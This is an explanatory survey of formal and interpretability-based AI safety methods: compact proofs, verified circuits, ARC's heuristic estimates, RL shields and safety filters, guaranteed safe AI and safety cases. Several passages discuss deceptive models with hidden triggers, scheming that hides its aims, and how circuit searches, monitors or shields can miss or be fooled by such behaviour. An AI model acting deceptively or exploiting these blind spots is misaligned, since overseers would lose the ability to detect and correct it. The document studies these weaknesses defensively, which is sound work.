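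This explanation makes it possible to limit the layer's error without running the layer on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The curve's slope is never steeper than 2, so the gap between a rectangle and the curve depends on the rectangle's width, which the program can read from the weights. The proven limit on the relative error was 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency, while the actual error was 3% to 5%. A limit below 100% shows that the explanation accounts for some of what the layer does, but these limits are more than ten times the actual error. Yip and colleagues say this is because they don't fully understand how errors in neighbouring rectangles cancel. They bounded only the error of this approximation and didn't prove how often the complete model adds correctly.

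Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, used compact proofs to choose between competing explanations. (The lead author isn't the Wu who developed VeriX.) Each of their networks takes two rearrangements of five objects and outputs the result of doing one after the other. There are 120 rearrangements, so there are 14,400 pairs. Two earlier teams had proposed different algorithms to explain how such networks work.

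Wu and colleagues' program first builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. This network is symmetric, so its correct answer leads by the same amount for every pair, and the program needs to run it only once. The program then calculates how far the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones. If the ideal network's correct answer leads by 5 points and the differences can reduce that lead by at most 3, the real network must also be right.

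They trained 100 networks and compared three proofs:

| Proof | Average proven accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Wu and colleagues' explanation | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |
| One earlier explanation | 0% | not reported |

The bound averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half the networks and 0% for most of the others. Inspection showed that many of the networks with a bound of 0% departed from the explanation. Among the 55 networks without these departures, the average bound was 91.7%. For at least one network the bound was exactly 100%, so the proof excludes every possible error in that case.

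The explanation with a bound of 0% had passed an earlier test in which researchers changed parts of a network and observed the effect on its output. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on a network for which they knew the explanation couldn't be true, and the results still supported it. Interventions can therefore refute an explanation but may give it only weak support. With compact proofs, by contrast, a high bound is strong evidence for an explanation, but a low bound may only mean that the program relies on overly pessimistic assumptions.

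Both projects use proofs mainly to measure how good an explanation is. AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025) presents this as the aim of Gross's research agenda, which judges interpretability by whether it helps people prove things they care about. For networks this small, checking every input gives a better guarantee in a few seconds. The practical case for compact proofs therefore depends on networks with too many inputs to check, and no one has yet produced a useful bound for such a network that is used in practice.

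### Circuits with a proof

A different use of proof is to establish that a circuit matches its network. In Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, the proof comes from a verification tool instead of a person's understanding. Let $f_G$ be the whole network and $f_C$ the circuit, with all other components fixed at constant values. The circuit is *input-robust* on a region $Z$ if

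$$\text{for all } z \in Z:\; \|f_C(z) - f_G(z)\| \le \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is the largest difference the user will tolerate. The region usually consists of all inputs within a small distance of some given images. In the example at the start of this section, the circuit that consists of only $x$ is input-robust for inputs from 0 to 0.9. If the region extends to 1 and $\delta$ is 0.1, the tool can find a counterexample such as $x = 1$.

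The second property concerns the constants, since setting a component to zero is arbitrary if it may never be zero in normal operation. A circuit is *patching-robust* if its output on the given images stays within $\delta$ of the network's output when the other components take any values they could jointly take on inputs in $Z$. The circuit $x$ fails this too if $Z$ extends to 1. At $x = 0.5$ the network outputs 0.5, but the second term can reach 1 elsewhere in $Z$, which would raise the circuit's output to 1.5.

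Verification tools normally examine one network at a time, so Hadad and colleagues combine the full network and the circuit into one larger network. In the input-robustness check, both halves receive the same input, and the tool has to prove that their outputs never differ by more than $\delta$. In the patching-robustness check, the circuit processes one of the given images, while the full network processes any input in the region and passes the values of its non-circuit components to the circuit.

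To find a small circuit, their algorithm starts with the whole network and goes through its components one at a time, removing a component for good if the tool can prove that the rest still meets the requirement. The deletion algorithm for sufficient explanations works in much the same way, but once freeing features has made an explanation insufficient, freeing more can't make it sufficient again. With circuits, removing a second component can restore a match that was broken by removing the first.

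### Four meanings of a minimal circuit

Hadad and colleagues illustrate this with a toy network that has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and six components:

- $v_1 = x_2$
- $v_2 = v_3 = x_1$
- $v_4 = v_5 = x_1 \oplus x_2$
- $v_6 = x_2 \oplus x_2 = 0$

The network combines all six components with XOR, written $\oplus$, which is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Two equal components cancel, so $v_2$ cancels $v_3$, $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, and the output is $x_2$. A circuit counts as faithful only if it also outputs $x_2$ for every input.

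| Kind of circuit | Requirement | Example | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing at least one of its components breaks the match | $v_1, v_6$ | $v_6$ does nothing |
| Locally minimal | Removing any single component breaks it | $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together is harmless |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | $v_2, v_4$ | A different circuit may be smaller |
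| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | $v_1$ | Another circuit of the same size |

The paper's example of a quasi-minimal circuit, $v_1$ to $v_5$, is correct, but this circuit is also locally minimal, so $v_1, v_6$ better shows the difference between the two properties. The removal algorithm can remove $v_6$, but then removing any other single component breaks the match, so it stops at $v_1$ to $v_5$, with five components when one would have been enough.

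The algorithm is more reliable if adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that this holds when the circuit must satisfy both kinds of robustness at once, the patching region includes the input region, and the network can produce, on a single input, any mixture of component values from different inputs. The algorithm then always finds a subset-minimal circuit. The third condition is demanding because components that depend on the same input usually can't vary independently.

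A subset-minimal circuit may still be larger than necessary. A method for estimating the excess uses a duality like the one between sufficient explanations and flip sets. It finds small groups of components that every faithful circuit must overlap with, then calculates the smallest set that overlaps with all the groups found so far. No faithful circuit can be smaller than this set. In some runs, the removal algorithm's circuit was exactly this size, which proves that it was as small as possible.

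### Results on image networks

Hadad and colleagues tested networks for photographs (CIFAR-10), handwritten digits (MNIST), traffic signs (GTSRB) and images from an aircraft taxiing on a runway (TaxiNet). The components were single units in the digit network and, in the other networks, convolutional filters, which detect a pattern anywhere in an image. For each dataset they searched for 100 circuits, once with sampled inputs and once with proofs from α,β-CROWN. The table shows how many of the circuits found with sampled inputs were robust across the whole region, and how long it took to find a circuit with a proof.

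| Data | Input-robust without proof | Time with proof | Patching-robust without proof | Time with proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 46.5% | 50 minutes | 46.4% | 90 minutes |
| MNIST | 19.2% | 10 minutes | 58.0% | 12 minutes |
| GTSRB | 27.6% | 17 minutes | 38.0% | 48 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 9.5% | 3 minutes | 57.1% | 3 minutes |

The circuits without a proof took less than a second each. The figures in the fourth column come from fixing the other components at zero. Fixing them at their average values gave similar results, between 33% and 63%. All the circuits with a proof were robust, as the method guarantees, and the input-robust ones had only about one to three more components than the sampled ones.

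These results are good evidence that a circuit's agreement with the network on samples is a poor guide to its agreement nearby. Hadad and colleagues overstate this when they write that even infinitesimal changes break the faithfulness of sampled circuits, since a substantial share of those circuits stayed faithful throughout the region. The networks are common benchmarks for verification tools and tiny by current standards. The researchers accept that verification can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, but expect their method to reach larger networks as the tools improve.

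A proof of robustness shows that the circuit is faithful to the network in the region, but the network can still behave badly there. The proof also doesn't reduce the work of verifying the network's safety, because the tool has to analyse the whole network to prove that the circuit matches it.

### Estimates instead of proofs

Gross and colleagues suggest that one way around structureless errors is to settle for guarantees about typical cases instead of worst-case proofs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their project, pursues this idea with *heuristic arguments*, which analyse a network's weights much as a proof would. A proof must allow for the worst combination of any errors it can't account for, but a heuristic argument treats them as unrelated unless the analysis has revealed a connection. For the 10,000 errors of size 0.01, this would give an estimated total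 of about 1 instead of the worst-case 100.

ARC wants to use such arguments to estimate how often a model would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* points out that running the model on random inputs and counting failures is extremely slow when failures are rare. It takes about three billion samples to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in a billion inputs. An estimate from the weights could take much less computation. For example, if a failure requires 30 independent conditions and each holds for half of all inputs, its probability is $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion, which can be calculated without observing the failure.

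The estimate depends on the assumption that the conditions are unrelated. If 20 of the 30 are really the same condition in different forms, only 11 separate conditions remain, and the true probability is $2^{-11}$, about one in 2,000. Because estimates, unlike proofs, can go wrong in this way, ARC's plan includes tools that detect structure as training adds it to the weights and use it to correct the estimates.

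*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes tests of several estimation methods on language models with one to four layers. ARC has since concentrated on simpler networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) presents a method that estimates a network's average output on random inputs without running the network. For wide networks, which have many units per layer, the method was more accurate than sampling in both theory and experiments. ARC has also developed methods for a broader family of problems involving random products and launched a public contest to improve its algorithms for random networks.

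However, the "random" networks have random weights and haven't learned anything. Training gives a network its abilities by creating connections between its parts, and these connections make the assumption of unrelated errors fail. A good estimate for an untrained network is therefore limited evidence about trained ones. ARC says it still needs, among other things, a way to handle trained structure and real-world inputs, such as the questions people ask ChatGPT.

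Paul Christiano, who returned to ARC as executive director in 2026, describes the programme as two bets in *Returning to ARC*. The first is that every regularity in a computation has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation isn't much harder than finding the behaviour was, so a training process could search for explanations automatically. He gives this less than even odds. He estimates a chance of about 10% that ARC achieves its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. He adds that nobody can currently predict from the weights how often a model like GPT-5.6 solves simple random maths problems, so they have to run it to find out.

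### Attackers and hidden behaviour

Of the three methods, a provably robust circuit offers the clearest protection against an input attacker. As long as the altered image stays within the region, the circuit remains a faithful account of the network, so the attacker can't make the explanation false the way Slack and colleagues' disguised models made LIME's explanations false. The attacker can still cause a wrong decision, and the proof doesn't apply outside the region. A compact proof protects an individual input only if it has established that the network gets that input right. A heuristic estimate offers little protection because it concerns a particular distribution of inputs, which an attacker doesn't have to follow.

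As with sufficient explanations, a deceptive model can't defeat any of these methods by lying. The difficulty is behaviour that appears only under rare conditions. Hilton's example is a model that behaves well until it detects that the year is 2032. If one in a billion inputs in the distribution indicates that year, a compact proof could correctly establish an accuracy of 99.9999999% even though the model fails on all of them.

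Searching for a small circuit can even remove the evidence of hidden behaviour. Suppose that the second term in the network $x + 10 \cdot \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.9)$ is the hidden behaviour, and an analyst asks for a circuit that matches the network on inputs from 0 to 0.9. The algorithm removes the second term because it has no effect on those inputs, and the tool produces a valid proof that the harmless-looking remainder is faithful on them. If the region extended to 1 and the tolerance were small enough, the term would have to stay in the circuit, and the analyst could examine it. The analyst therefore has to choose a region that includes the trigger without knowing what the trigger is.

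Christiano hopes that a heuristic argument explaining why a model does well in training would also predict when it will stop doing well, for instance because it tells the truth only when it believes it is in training. Predicting catastrophic outputs this way would still require a definition of a catastrophic output. ARC warns that if a separate program has to recognise catastrophes, a smarter model could fool it.

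The explanation might also leave out the deception. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, part of a series by the former ARC researcher David Matolcsi, objects that an explanation has limited room and should use it on whatever makes the model perform well. Scheming, in which a model hides its aims until it can act on them, may contribute nothing to performance in training. The method would still have to explain it reliably, without using room on countless other things that also don't matter for performance. In a 2026 reply, a researcher who had returned to ARC wrote that the answers to most such questions had become much clearer and bolder in the past year, though not necessarily more comforting.

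## Explanation and keeping a system within safe states

A developer who can't tell whether a model has hidden aims can still restrict what it does, for example by proving that the system never leaves a set of safe states. Some of these proofs depend on the controller being simple, while others require no knowledge of its internals.

### Safe sets and permitted actions

Suppose a robot drives towards a wall and must not hit it. Once a second it can raise its speed by 1 metre per second, lower it by 1 or keep it, and it then moves at the new speed for a second. A state can be unsafe before anything has gone wrong. At a speed of 4 and 5 metres from the wall, even a robot that brakes as hard as possible will cover 3 metres, then 2, and hit the wall. From speed $v$ it needs $v(v-1)/2$ metres to stop, so the safe states are those in which the gap $g$ satisfies

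$$g > \frac{v(v-1)}{2}.$$

From any safe state, braking leads to another safe state, and keeping the same speed sometimes does too. At a speed of 4 and a gap of 11 metres, the robot can keep its speed, because it will have 7 metres left and needs more than 6. With a gap of 7 metres, it has to brake.

In general, let $\Omega$ be a set of states, $A(s)$ the permitted actions in state $s$, $D$ the possible disturbances, such as gusts of wind, and $f(s,a,d)$ the next state. The set $\Omega$ is *invariant* if

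$$\text{for all } s \in \Omega,\; a \in A(s),\; d \in D:\quad f(s,a,d) \in \Omega.$$

If no state in $\Omega$ breaks the safety rule and every state has at least one permitted action, a system that starts in $\Omega$ can run forever without breaking the rule. The proof only needs to cover a single step, because each permitted action leads to a state in $\Omega$, where the same argument applies.

On an icy road, no action may be completely safe, so engineers calculate probabilities instead. Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of a state as the lowest probability of breaking the rule within the next $h$ steps that any policy can achieve. A *policy* is a method of choosing an action in each state. The risk of an action $a$ is the average risk of the states it can lead to:

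$$\text{risk}(s,a,h) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\;\text{risk}(s',h-1).$$

An action counts as safe if its risk is at most a threshold $\epsilon$, which the user sets.

Both numbers can make the guarantee weaker than it sounds. With $h = 1$, the robot could keep its speed of 4 at a gap of 7 because it would still be 3 metres from the wall a second later, even though it would then be too late to stop.

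The threshold applies to one action at a time. The formula assumes the system takes the safest actions afterwards, so it ignores risks the system may take later. Suppose a robot can wait without risk or try a manoeuvre that ends in a crash 5% of the time and otherwise leaves it where it was. With $\epsilon = 0.075$, the threshold permits every attempt, but after 14 attempts the chance of a crash is over 50%. This problem disappears if $\epsilon = 0$ and $h$ is unlimited, because the states with zero risk then form an invariant set.

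### Policies simple enough to verify

In *reinforcement learning*, a system learns a policy by trial and error, and the policy is usually a neural network. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, replaced the network with a decision tree that they could verify. Their method, VIPER, uses the trained network as a teacher and repeats three steps:

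1. Let the latest tree control the system (in the first round, the network does this) and record the states it gets into.
2. Look up which action the network would take in each of these states.
3. Train a new tree on all the examples so far, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly.

The tree itself has to control the system because its mistakes lead to situations that the network would never get into. The weights keep the tree small, since it doesn't have to copy the network where any action would work. The trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes and got perfect scores in the video game Pong, in a simplified version of it, and in balancing a pole on a moving cart.

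In the simplified Pong, a player moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen and loses if the ball gets past it. Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. This would cover a game of any length, because each return starts a new stretch of at most 40 steps. Within each region of states, the tree always chooses the same action, so the ball and paddle move according to a linear formula. A solver can therefore check the infinitely many starting positions at once.

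The tree had a perfect score in play, but the solver found a starting position from which it lost. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, which changed the game rather than the policy.

Their results for the cart and pole are more limited. One check covers only the first ten time steps and uses a linear approximation of the physics. Another works in continuous time with a more accurate approximation, and finds a region from which the pole always returns to upright. It does this by finding a quantity, similar to energy, that keeps falling until the pole is upright. The states where this quantity is below a certain level form an invariant set, because the system could leave only if the quantity rose.

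Continuous time matters because a system can break a rule between two checks. A drone flying at 10 metres per second, with its position checked ten times a second, moves a metre between checks, far enough to clip a building. In 2023, Schilling and colleagues verified tree policies for systems that move in continuous time, using *reachability analysis*, which calculates all the states a system could reach.

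*VESPA* (2026) applies reachability analysis to trees that act at discrete time steps. It divides a region of possible states along the tree's splits so that each piece has a single action, calculates where each piece can move, and repeats this for a fixed number of steps.

A thermostat shows why the splits help. Suppose it turns the heating on below 20 degrees, which raises the temperature by 1 to 2 degrees per step, and turns it off otherwise, which lets the temperature fall by up to 1 degree per step. If the temperature starts between 18 and 22, it will be between 19 and 22 after one step, whether or not it started below 20. This range lies inside the original one, so the temperature always stays between 18 and 22. An analysis that ignored the split would have to allow for heating at 22 degrees and cooling at 18, so it could only guarantee a temperature between 17 and 24 after one step.

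The calculated region is sometimes larger than the true one, which can cause false alarms but not missed violations. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) notes that this excess can accumulate over steps, though working step by step is often more practical than encoding the whole period as one large problem. It also converts the network into an equivalent tree, whereas VIPER's tree only imitates the network, so a proof about VIPER's tree doesn't apply if the developer installs the network.

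These trees are easier to verify than networks, but people can't always follow them. A tree with 999 nodes has 500 leaves if every question has two answers. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the rules behind a VIPER tree's action can always be computed, but that people can't do the calculations for a deep tree. Bastani and colleagues were aiming for verification, not readability. Their proof works because the policy takes a single action throughout each region, and it doesn't depend on anyone reading the tree.

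### A shield that comes with explanations

A developer can also leave the network in control and add a *shield*, which blocks any action whose calculated risk is too high. The guarantee then comes from the shield and holds however the network chooses among the remaining actions. Rieder and colleagues calculate the risks from a *world model*, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. They sort the states into four classes:

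| State | Risk of the available actions | What the shield permits |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | At most $\epsilon$ for all of them | Every action |
| Critical | At most $\epsilon$ for some, higher for others | Only actions with a risk of at most $\epsilon$ |
| Dangerous | Above $\epsilon$ for all, but the rule isn't broken yet | Only the action with the lowest risk |
| Unsafe | The rule is already broken | No action |

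A shield is usually a long table of states and permitted actions, which is as hard to understand as a network. Rieder and colleagues therefore add explanations at three levels. In their main example, an operator asks why a vehicle at position 3 can't keep its speed with an obstacle at position 7.

- **Level 1** is a decision tree that gives the class of the state. This state is critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away.
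- **Level 2** is a tree for the actions. Only braking is safe because the distance is less than 5 metres. With more than 5 metres, keeping the same speed would be safe too.
- **Level 3** shows what a blocked action would lead to. If the vehicle kept its speed, it would be at position 5 in the next step, and even braking would then lead to a collision within two steps.

When the outcome depends on chance, Level 3 lists the most likely paths to a violation until their total probability exceeds the threshold. In a game on a slippery frozen lake, for example, the listed paths into a hole have a total probability of 0.08, above the threshold of 0.075. A reader with the world model can add up these probabilities herself. But she also has to know that the paths use the safest actions after the blocked one, which the paths alone don't prove. Otherwise, poor choices afterwards could make a harmless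 action look dangerous.

The next table shows the sizes of shields and trees for simulated motorway driving and for an aircraft taxiing on a runway. The shield column gives the size of the lookup table, and the other columns give the number of nodes in each tree.

| Task | Shield | Single tree | Level 1 tree | Level 2 tree (average) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
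| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |
| Taxiing | 1,105 | 39 | 21 | 6 |
| Taxiing on slippery ground | 1,107 | 37 | 33 | 5 |

Rieder and colleagues describe the trees as several orders of magnitude smaller than the shield, which is true for the largest shield, but for the smallest shield they are about 50 times smaller. Much of the reduction comes from simply using a tree, and splitting the explanation into levels helps mainly when the speed can vary. Individual trees can also be well above the average size. With two lanes and variable speed, one Level 2 tree had 81 nodes.

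The small trees also depend on quantities the researchers defined by hand, such as the distance that would remain if the car accelerated. Rieder and colleagues measured explainability by the number of nodes and left a user study to future work.

The Level 1 tree classifies every state in the model correctly, so it can't misrepresent the shield the way LIME can misrepresent a network. But the tree isn't part of the guarantee, because the shield would still block the same actions if a programming error mislabelled a leaf. The explanations also don't cover why the network picks one permitted action over another.

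### Learned estimates of risk

*xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) makes a stronger claim, describing safety as a product of explanation. Its method needs no world model. It trains one neural network to estimate from experience how likely an action is to lead to a safety violation, and another to estimate how much the action helps with the task. The explanation is a diagram that groups similar states, shows which actions connect the groups, and labels each group with both estimates.

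They tested this on a simulated agent that has to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. They used the diagram to find the states with the highest estimated risk, and forced the agent to take harmful actions in those states. At an attack rate of 50%, this reduced the agent's safety by about 72%. They then added a shield that replaces an action with one from a separate safety policy when the estimated risk is too high, and the agent became much safer under the same attack.

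The explanation helped show where the agent was weak, but the shield made the agent safer. The shield uses the risk estimates directly and doesn't need the diagram.

These estimates aren't very accurate. Shefin and colleagues write in their introduction that the error stayed below 33.5% even under attack, but their table of results gives 33.2% for one agent and between 43% and 63% for the other four. The actions in the diagram matched the agent's real ones 63% of the time without an attack and 43% with one.

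In user studies with 270 people, those who saw the full explanation answered 77% of questions about the protected agents correctly, compared with 74% for those who saw a diagram without the estimates. Both groups answered 60% correctly for unprotected agents under attack. Between 70% and 90% of those who saw the full explanation could tell which of two agents was safer, but those who saw the plain diagram did about as well.

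None of this proves that the shielded agent stays within a safe set of states. A network that underestimates the risk in one state would let a harmful action through, and an adversary only has to find that state. Rieder and colleagues compute risks that are exact for their world model, but someone first has to supply an accurate model.

### Attacks on the sensors, the model and the rule

Suppose an input attacker makes the sensor in the braking example report the obstacle at position 17 instead of 7. The distance then appears to be 14 metres, which is outside the critical range, so the shield lets the vehicle keep its speed. The explanation that the obstacle is more than 10 metres away is faithful to the shield's reasoning but false, because the obstacle is actually 4 metres away.

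Rober, Rose and How (2026), in *GUARDIAN*, developed a defence for systems in which a neural network estimates the state from sensor readings such as camera images. It assumes a limit on how much the attacker can change each reading. A verification tool uses this limit to calculate a set $\bar{X}$ that must contain the true state. A *safety filter*, which replaces unsafe actions with safer ones, then checks the proposed action $u$ for every state in this set and every disturbance:

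$$\min_{s \in \bar{X},\; d \in D} V(f(s,u,d)) \ge 0.$$

Here $V$ assigns each state a number, which is at least zero if the system can still stay safe under any disturbance. For the robot and the wall, $V$ would be the gap left after braking as hard as possible. If the proposed action fails the check, the filter chooses the action whose worst-case outcome is best.

Suppose the robot is moving at 4 metres per second and measures a gap of 11 metres, but an attacker may have shifted the reading by up to 2 metres. An ordinary filter lets the robot keep its speed. If the true gap is 9 metres, the robot will have 5 metres left after one second, which is too little to stop. A filter that allows for gaps from 9 to 13 metres makes the robot brake immediately.

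Sometimes no action passes the check for every possible state. Rober and colleagues prove that the true state still stays in the safe set, assuming one control input, known physics and limited disturbances. The proof also requires that, near the edge of the safe set, the same direction of control is right for every state the system could be in. This last condition can fail if an aircraft could be slightly to the left or right of a pillar, because the safe direction to turn depends on which side it is on. The system has to check while it's running that the uncertainty about its state is small enough for the proof to apply.

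In a simulation, an attack on the camera images steered a taxiing aircraft off the runway. With the new filter, the aircraft stayed on the runway, as did 100,000 other simulated trajectories consistent with the same readings. Each step took about 0.03 seconds. In another simulation, a vehicle measured its distance from four landmarks. An ordinary filter let it leave a 10-metre square, while the new one kept it inside. Three competing filters failed in a simple test with a stronger attack. Two let the system leave the safe set, and the third couldn't find a valid action.

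These systems are small. The runway images had only 8 by 16 pixels. The calculation of $V$ divides the possible states into a grid, and with 100 grid points per dimension, three dimensions need a million points and six need a trillion. The proof doesn't apply to an attacker who exceeds the assumed limit, for example by covering the lens. It also doesn't tell the operator why the filter stepped in, though the guarantee doesn't depend on such an explanation.

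None of these guarantees holds if a disturbance is outside the assumed range. The thermostat's safe range was correctly proved for falls of up to 1 degree per step, so it no longer holds if someone opens a window and the temperature falls by 3 degrees in one step.

The world model can also be wrong without an attack. In a motorway task with three lanes and variable speed, Rieder and colleagues found that a few crashes happened during training, even though the shield was supposed to allow no risk. They attribute the crashes to inaccuracies in the world model. An attacker could do more damage by steering the system towards situations the model gets wrong.

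Finally, the rule may not cover the harm that matters. The motorway shield keeps a distance of 20 metres from other vehicles, but its rule doesn't cover pedestrians. With a readable explanation, a safety engineer can find this gap before anyone gets hurt. The trees reproduce the shield exactly, so it can't respond to anything that none of them tests. If she sees only lanes, speeds and distances between vehicles in the trees, she knows that the shield ignores pedestrians.

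A shield works against a deceptive model because it judges actions by their calculated consequences, but the model may be able to learn where the calculation is wrong. A dishonest provider can get around the shield more easily by writing a rule or world model that suits its interests.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose using the same approach for much more powerful systems. A guaranteed safe system in their sense has three components:

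- A *world model* describes how the system's outputs affect the world.
- A *safety specification* states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A *verifier* proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or calculates a limit on the probability that it doesn't.

Rieder and colleagues' shield is a small example, with its table of probabilities, its rule about distance and its calculation of risk.

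Part of the argument for this approach is that testing may fail against adversaries. Skalse and colleagues point out that testers had spent months on ChatGPT before its release, yet users got around its safety measures within a day. An attacker may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a deceptive model might recognise the tests.

The proposal requires people to understand only some components. The AI system itself can remain a black box, as long as the verifier can establish that it or its outputs meet the specification. People don't have to understand the proof either, only the program that checks it, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* says needs just a few hundred lines of code. By contrast, Skalse and colleagues want the world model to be interpretable, because people have to judge whether it is true. The specification should also be open to outsiders, so that regulators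 and the public can challenge what it treats as acceptable.

#### Is the world too complicated to model?

The most common objection is that nobody can write an accurate enough model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies first that the model can include its own uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most $p$ at each step, a proof about $n$ steps should hold in reality with probability at least $(1-p)^n$. With $p = 0.001$, this minimum is about 90% for 100 steps but only 37% for 1,000. An adversary can also make errors more frequent, so the limit $p$ has to hold in the situations an adversary can create, and it's hard to see how anyone would measure that.

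The second reply is that an AI system that can carry out complicated plans reliably enough to threaten humanity must predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. This inference seems hasty, because a harmful plan only has to work in one course of events, while a proof of safety has to cover everything that might happen. People may also be unable to read the AI system's own model, and the paper itself suggests that it may be impossible for a model of human behaviour to be both interpretable and highly accurate.

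One proposal is to model people as a set of possible behaviours and require the proof to cover all of them. Such a model can be simple and correct, but it may rule out almost everything useful the system could do. For example, a car that must always be able to stop for a pedestrian stepping out 1 metre ahead can't drive faster than about 14 km/h, even if it reacts instantly and brakes at 8 metres per second squared.

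The third reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit. That's true, and it's probably the best argument for the proposal. Making assumptions explicit lets people challenge them, but it doesn't show that they hold.

#### Can anyone specify harm?

A rule that a chatbot must never give harmful advice is harder to write down than a rule about collisions, because whether advice is harmful depends on the person and the situation, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure that usually correlates with harm may stop doing so once a capable system optimises against it. This is a form of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

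One alternative would be to require that the system never give advice it believes is harmful. But the verifier would then need a reliable way to read the system's beliefs, which brings back the problem of explaining a black box.

Skalse and colleagues answer that most other approaches to safety also need a formal statement of what the system should do. This shows that the difficulty is widespread but doesn't solve it. Their more practical answer is to start with narrow rules, for example by building DNA synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens or computers that nobody can log into without the right credentials. They also note that a rule for a whole system can be easier to write than rules for its parts. It's hard to define mathematically what counts as recognising a pedestrian, but easier to define a collision.

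#### Can a verifier cope with such systems?

Proving even simple properties of ordinary software takes a lot of expert work. Skalse and colleagues hope that AI systems can do most of it, and suggest training one that only works with a theorem prover and never learns to act in the wider world. A false proof from an untrusted system would do no harm, because a small proof-checking program would reject it. However, faster proofs wouldn't correct a wrong world model. Attackers have broken some formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware that the proofs had left out.

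The proposal therefore includes monitoring the world for signs that the model is wrong and handing control to a simpler backup system when they appear. A car can't switch itself off on a motorway, so the backup has to bring it to a safe stop, which requires its own safe set. The monitor also creates a new vulnerability, because an attacker who knows which readings trigger it could force cars to stop whenever he likes, without making any of them break its safety rule.

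## Interpretability as evidence for the safety of large language models

Nobody has yet produced the world model and specification that a verifier would need to prove a large language model safe in general use. Developers still have to decide whether to train and release such models, and some now want to base these decisions on a *safety case*. This is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Interpretability could contribute to a safety case if researchers could use it to establish that a model has no hidden harmful goal.

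### What a safety case has to show

Safety cases come from safety-critical industries, as Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) explain in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them for developers of the most capable AI systems, who should be able to explain why they think a system doesn't pose an unacceptable risk. Anthropic uses the UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which limits a safety case to a given application in a given environment. A safety case for a chatbot that only answers questions therefore wouldn't cover the same model once it can run commands on a company's servers.

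Anthropic published sketches of safety arguments and thought it was probably infeasible to guarantee mathematically that an AI system is safe in the real world. It wanted an argument that others could check, ideally with a bound on the probability of catastrophe. If an argument needs four claims to be true and each has at most a 1% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false is at most 4%, even if the claims are related. The harder part is justifying the 1% bound for each claim.

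Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, write that critical computer systems typically have to fail less than once in a billion uses. Tests alone can rarely justify such a low failure rate, because that would take billions of tests without a failure. Engineers therefore also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are and how the design deals with them.

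Bloomfield and Rushby consider a thorough understanding of machine learning systems infeasible, because a trained network's workings are opaque. They call proposals for guaranteed safe AI speculative and prefer designs that put as little trust as possible in the AI component. Mechanistic interpretability is an attempt to provide that understanding.

Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes storing each safety claim as a machine-readable record, with its evidence and the conditions under which it holds, and combining the records automatically into a safety case. One property Zhao mentions is the absence of deceptive circuits. A record of that claim can identify the network an analyst examined, but it can't show that the examination would have found a deceptive circuit if one existed.

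Combining the records can also overstate robustness. Zhao suggests that if two models withstand an attack on 80% and 60% of inputs, a conservative figure for the two voting together is 60%. But if they never fail on the same input, both are right on only 40%, so a system that needs both votes would do worse than either model alone.

### Finding nothing

If a search finds no harmful goal in a model, that is evidence that the model has none only to the extent that the search would have found one if it existed.

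Let $p$ be the probability, before the search, that the model has a harmful goal, and let $s$ be the probability that the search finds such a goal if it exists. If the search never raises a false alarm, the probability that the model has a harmful goal after a search that finds nothing is

$$\frac{p(1-s)}{p(1-s) + 1 - p}.$$

With $p = 10\%$ and $s = 80\%$, the probability falls to about 2.2%. If $s$ is zero, the probability stays at 10%, no matter how long the search took.

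Estimating $s$ is difficult. Researchers can train models with known hidden goals and count how many of them an inspection finds. If it finds eight out of ten, its detection rate for planted goals is 80%. A goal that developed during ordinary training could be harder to find, especially if the model acts to hide it.

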